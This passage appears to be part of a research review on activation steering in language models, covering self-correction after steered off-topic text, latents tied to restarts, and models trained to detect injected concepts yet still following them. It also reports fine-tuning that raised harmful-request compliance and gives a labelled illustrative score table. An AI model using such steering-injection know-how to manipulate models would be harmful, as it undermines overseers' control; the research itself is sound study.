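The 2–3% rate for steered responses is somewhat too low for a fair comparison, because the researchers kept only questions on which the steered model had written a lot of off-topic text. They did this to get long enough excerpts, but it excluded questions where the model corrected itself early. Even so, the overall rate of 7.4% for steered responses is no higher than most of the unsteered rates. The control therefore undermines the strongest reading of the original result, that a restart shows the model monitors its own activations.

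A study of unsteered models also supports the explanation from text. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a school maths problem, had another model insert an error, and then let the original model continue. The error reduced the share of problems solved from 96% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 91% to 12% for Gemma 2 27B. Llama also did better than Gemma in the steering study, so at least part of its advantage there may be a general ability to recover from bad text.

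Models are also much worse at correcting errors in their own answers than in someone else's text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models the same errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. On average, models reached the right answer about a third as often when the error was in their own answer. This may help explain why restarts are rare. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap without any training.

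### After the restart

After a restart, the steered model has to stay on topic while the vector still pushes it away. It can do this partly because its latest text is on topic again, and models tend to stay on the topic of recent text. To measure this effect, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 episodes in which the model had corrected itself. Text written with no on-topic passage before it scored 8.7. Text that continued an on-topic passage, equal in length to the part after the correction, scored 30.4. The text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5.

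On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, from mechanisms inside the model that become active during the correction, or from the model using the vector itself as a clue to what to avoid. Tsui's result with "Wait" makes the wording explanation plausible, because it shows that one word can change what a model does with the text before it.

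The remaining gap may also be smaller than it looks. By definition, resistance requires the later attempt to be better than the first, so the text after the correction in these 447 episodes comes from answers selected for turning out well. The other two conditions had no such selection.

### Latents linked to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for latents that contribute to restarts. They took one unsteered answer to each of the 38 questions, shuffled the answers so that none matched its question, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, the share of responses with a restart fell by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce restarts.

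This is good evidence that the latents contribute, but not that they form a circuit that monitors activations. The search used ordinary text with no injection, so it picked out latents that respond to an answer that doesn't fit its question. During steering, they were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of an answer as in answers that needed no correction, as expected if they respond to the text. Eight of the 26 were on average more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones. The current version of the paper therefore calls them "self-correction-associated" latents instead of "off-topic detectors", the earlier name.

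On 20 new questions, the success rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8% when the researchers removed all 26 latents, to 3.3% when they removed only the 18 that are more active on mismatched answers, and to 2.9% when they removed only the other eight. Each condition had about 240 responses, so these rates correspond to twelve, nine, eight and seven successes, too few to rank the groups. The 25% reduction could understate how much the latents contribute in ordinary runs, since later components may compensate for their removal as they do for other ablations.

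### Detecting an injection without undoing it

A model might also report that someone has altered its activations. *Steering Awareness* tested whether such reports can help a model resist steering. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts to report whether a concept had been injected into their activations and which one, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false reports when nothing was injected.

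This ability didn't protect the models. The researchers steered five of them toward plausible wrong answers on 150 factual questions. All five gave those answers more often than before the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

Part of this increase arises because the original models often produced incoherent text at high strengths, which the test doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The training also did general damage. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% before training, and Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 83% to 13%. The results show that a model can detect most injections and still follow them, but they don't establish that detection makes a model easier to steer.

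As described earlier, the layers after the injection turn the disturbance toward a direction tied to detection. The researchers predicted what the disturbance would have become by layer 41 of Gemma 2 9B and added this prediction there directly, skipping the layers in between. The model then reported an injection 50% of the time, the same rate as in a full steered run. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 33%. The layers in between thus convert the vector into a signal that the model can report, and they can do this without removing the vector's other effects.

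Models without this special training can sometimes detect injections too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which by default answers "No" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Many features just after the injection respond to the vector and suppress later "gate" features that favour "No". Ablating the top gate features lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when the researchers started the answer with a statement that there was an injection, the model still named the right concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before the ablation. Detection and identification therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms. The correct names also mean that later layers didn't fully cancel the information about the concept.

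*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether accurate detection is self-monitoring, since a model might just be responding to an irregularity and reporting it. Either way, detection only requires the model to answer a question about the disturbance, while layer-level compensation requires later components to counteract it and self-correction requires the model to write better text.

### A test of the link with layer-level compensation

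No result so far connects self-correction in text with the decay of injected vectors in later layers. The rate of restarts can't show this decay, because the researchers set each vector's strength by its effect on the first attempt. If later layers cancelled half of a vector, the researchers would choose a stronger one. If later layers cancelled nearly all of it, the answer would stay on topic and the model would not restart.

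A test of the link would have to block the compensation and leave the model's reaction to its own text unchanged:

1. Take steered answers in which the model restarted, cut each one just after the restart phrase, and let the model continue with the vector still active.
2. At every new token, also run the same text through the model without the vector. Since the text is identical, any difference between the two runs comes from the vector.
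3. At each later layer, find the part of this difference in the layer's output that points against the vector. This part is the compensation.
4. Repeat the continuations with this part removed and everything else left alone.
5. Do the same after on-topic text of equal length with no restart. As a further control, remove an equally large part in a random direction.

The invented scores below show how three possible outcomes would differ.

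| Condition | After a restart | After ordinary on-topic text |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation intact | 45 | 30 |
| Blocked, outcome A | 45 | 30 |
| Blocked, outcome B | 35 | 20 |
| Blocked, outcome C | 25 | 28 |

In outcome A, compensation plays no part in the recovery. In outcome B, later layers oppose the vector by the same amount in both cases, so compensation helps the model stay on topic, but the restart doesn't strengthen it. Only outcome C would link compensation specifically to self-correction, because the model would depend on compensation much more after it corrects itself.

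The subtraction method that Shih and colleagues used would be a further check. If subtracting the vector at a late layer makes the text after a restart much better, the vector was still affecting the answer at that point, and the model had recovered despite it.
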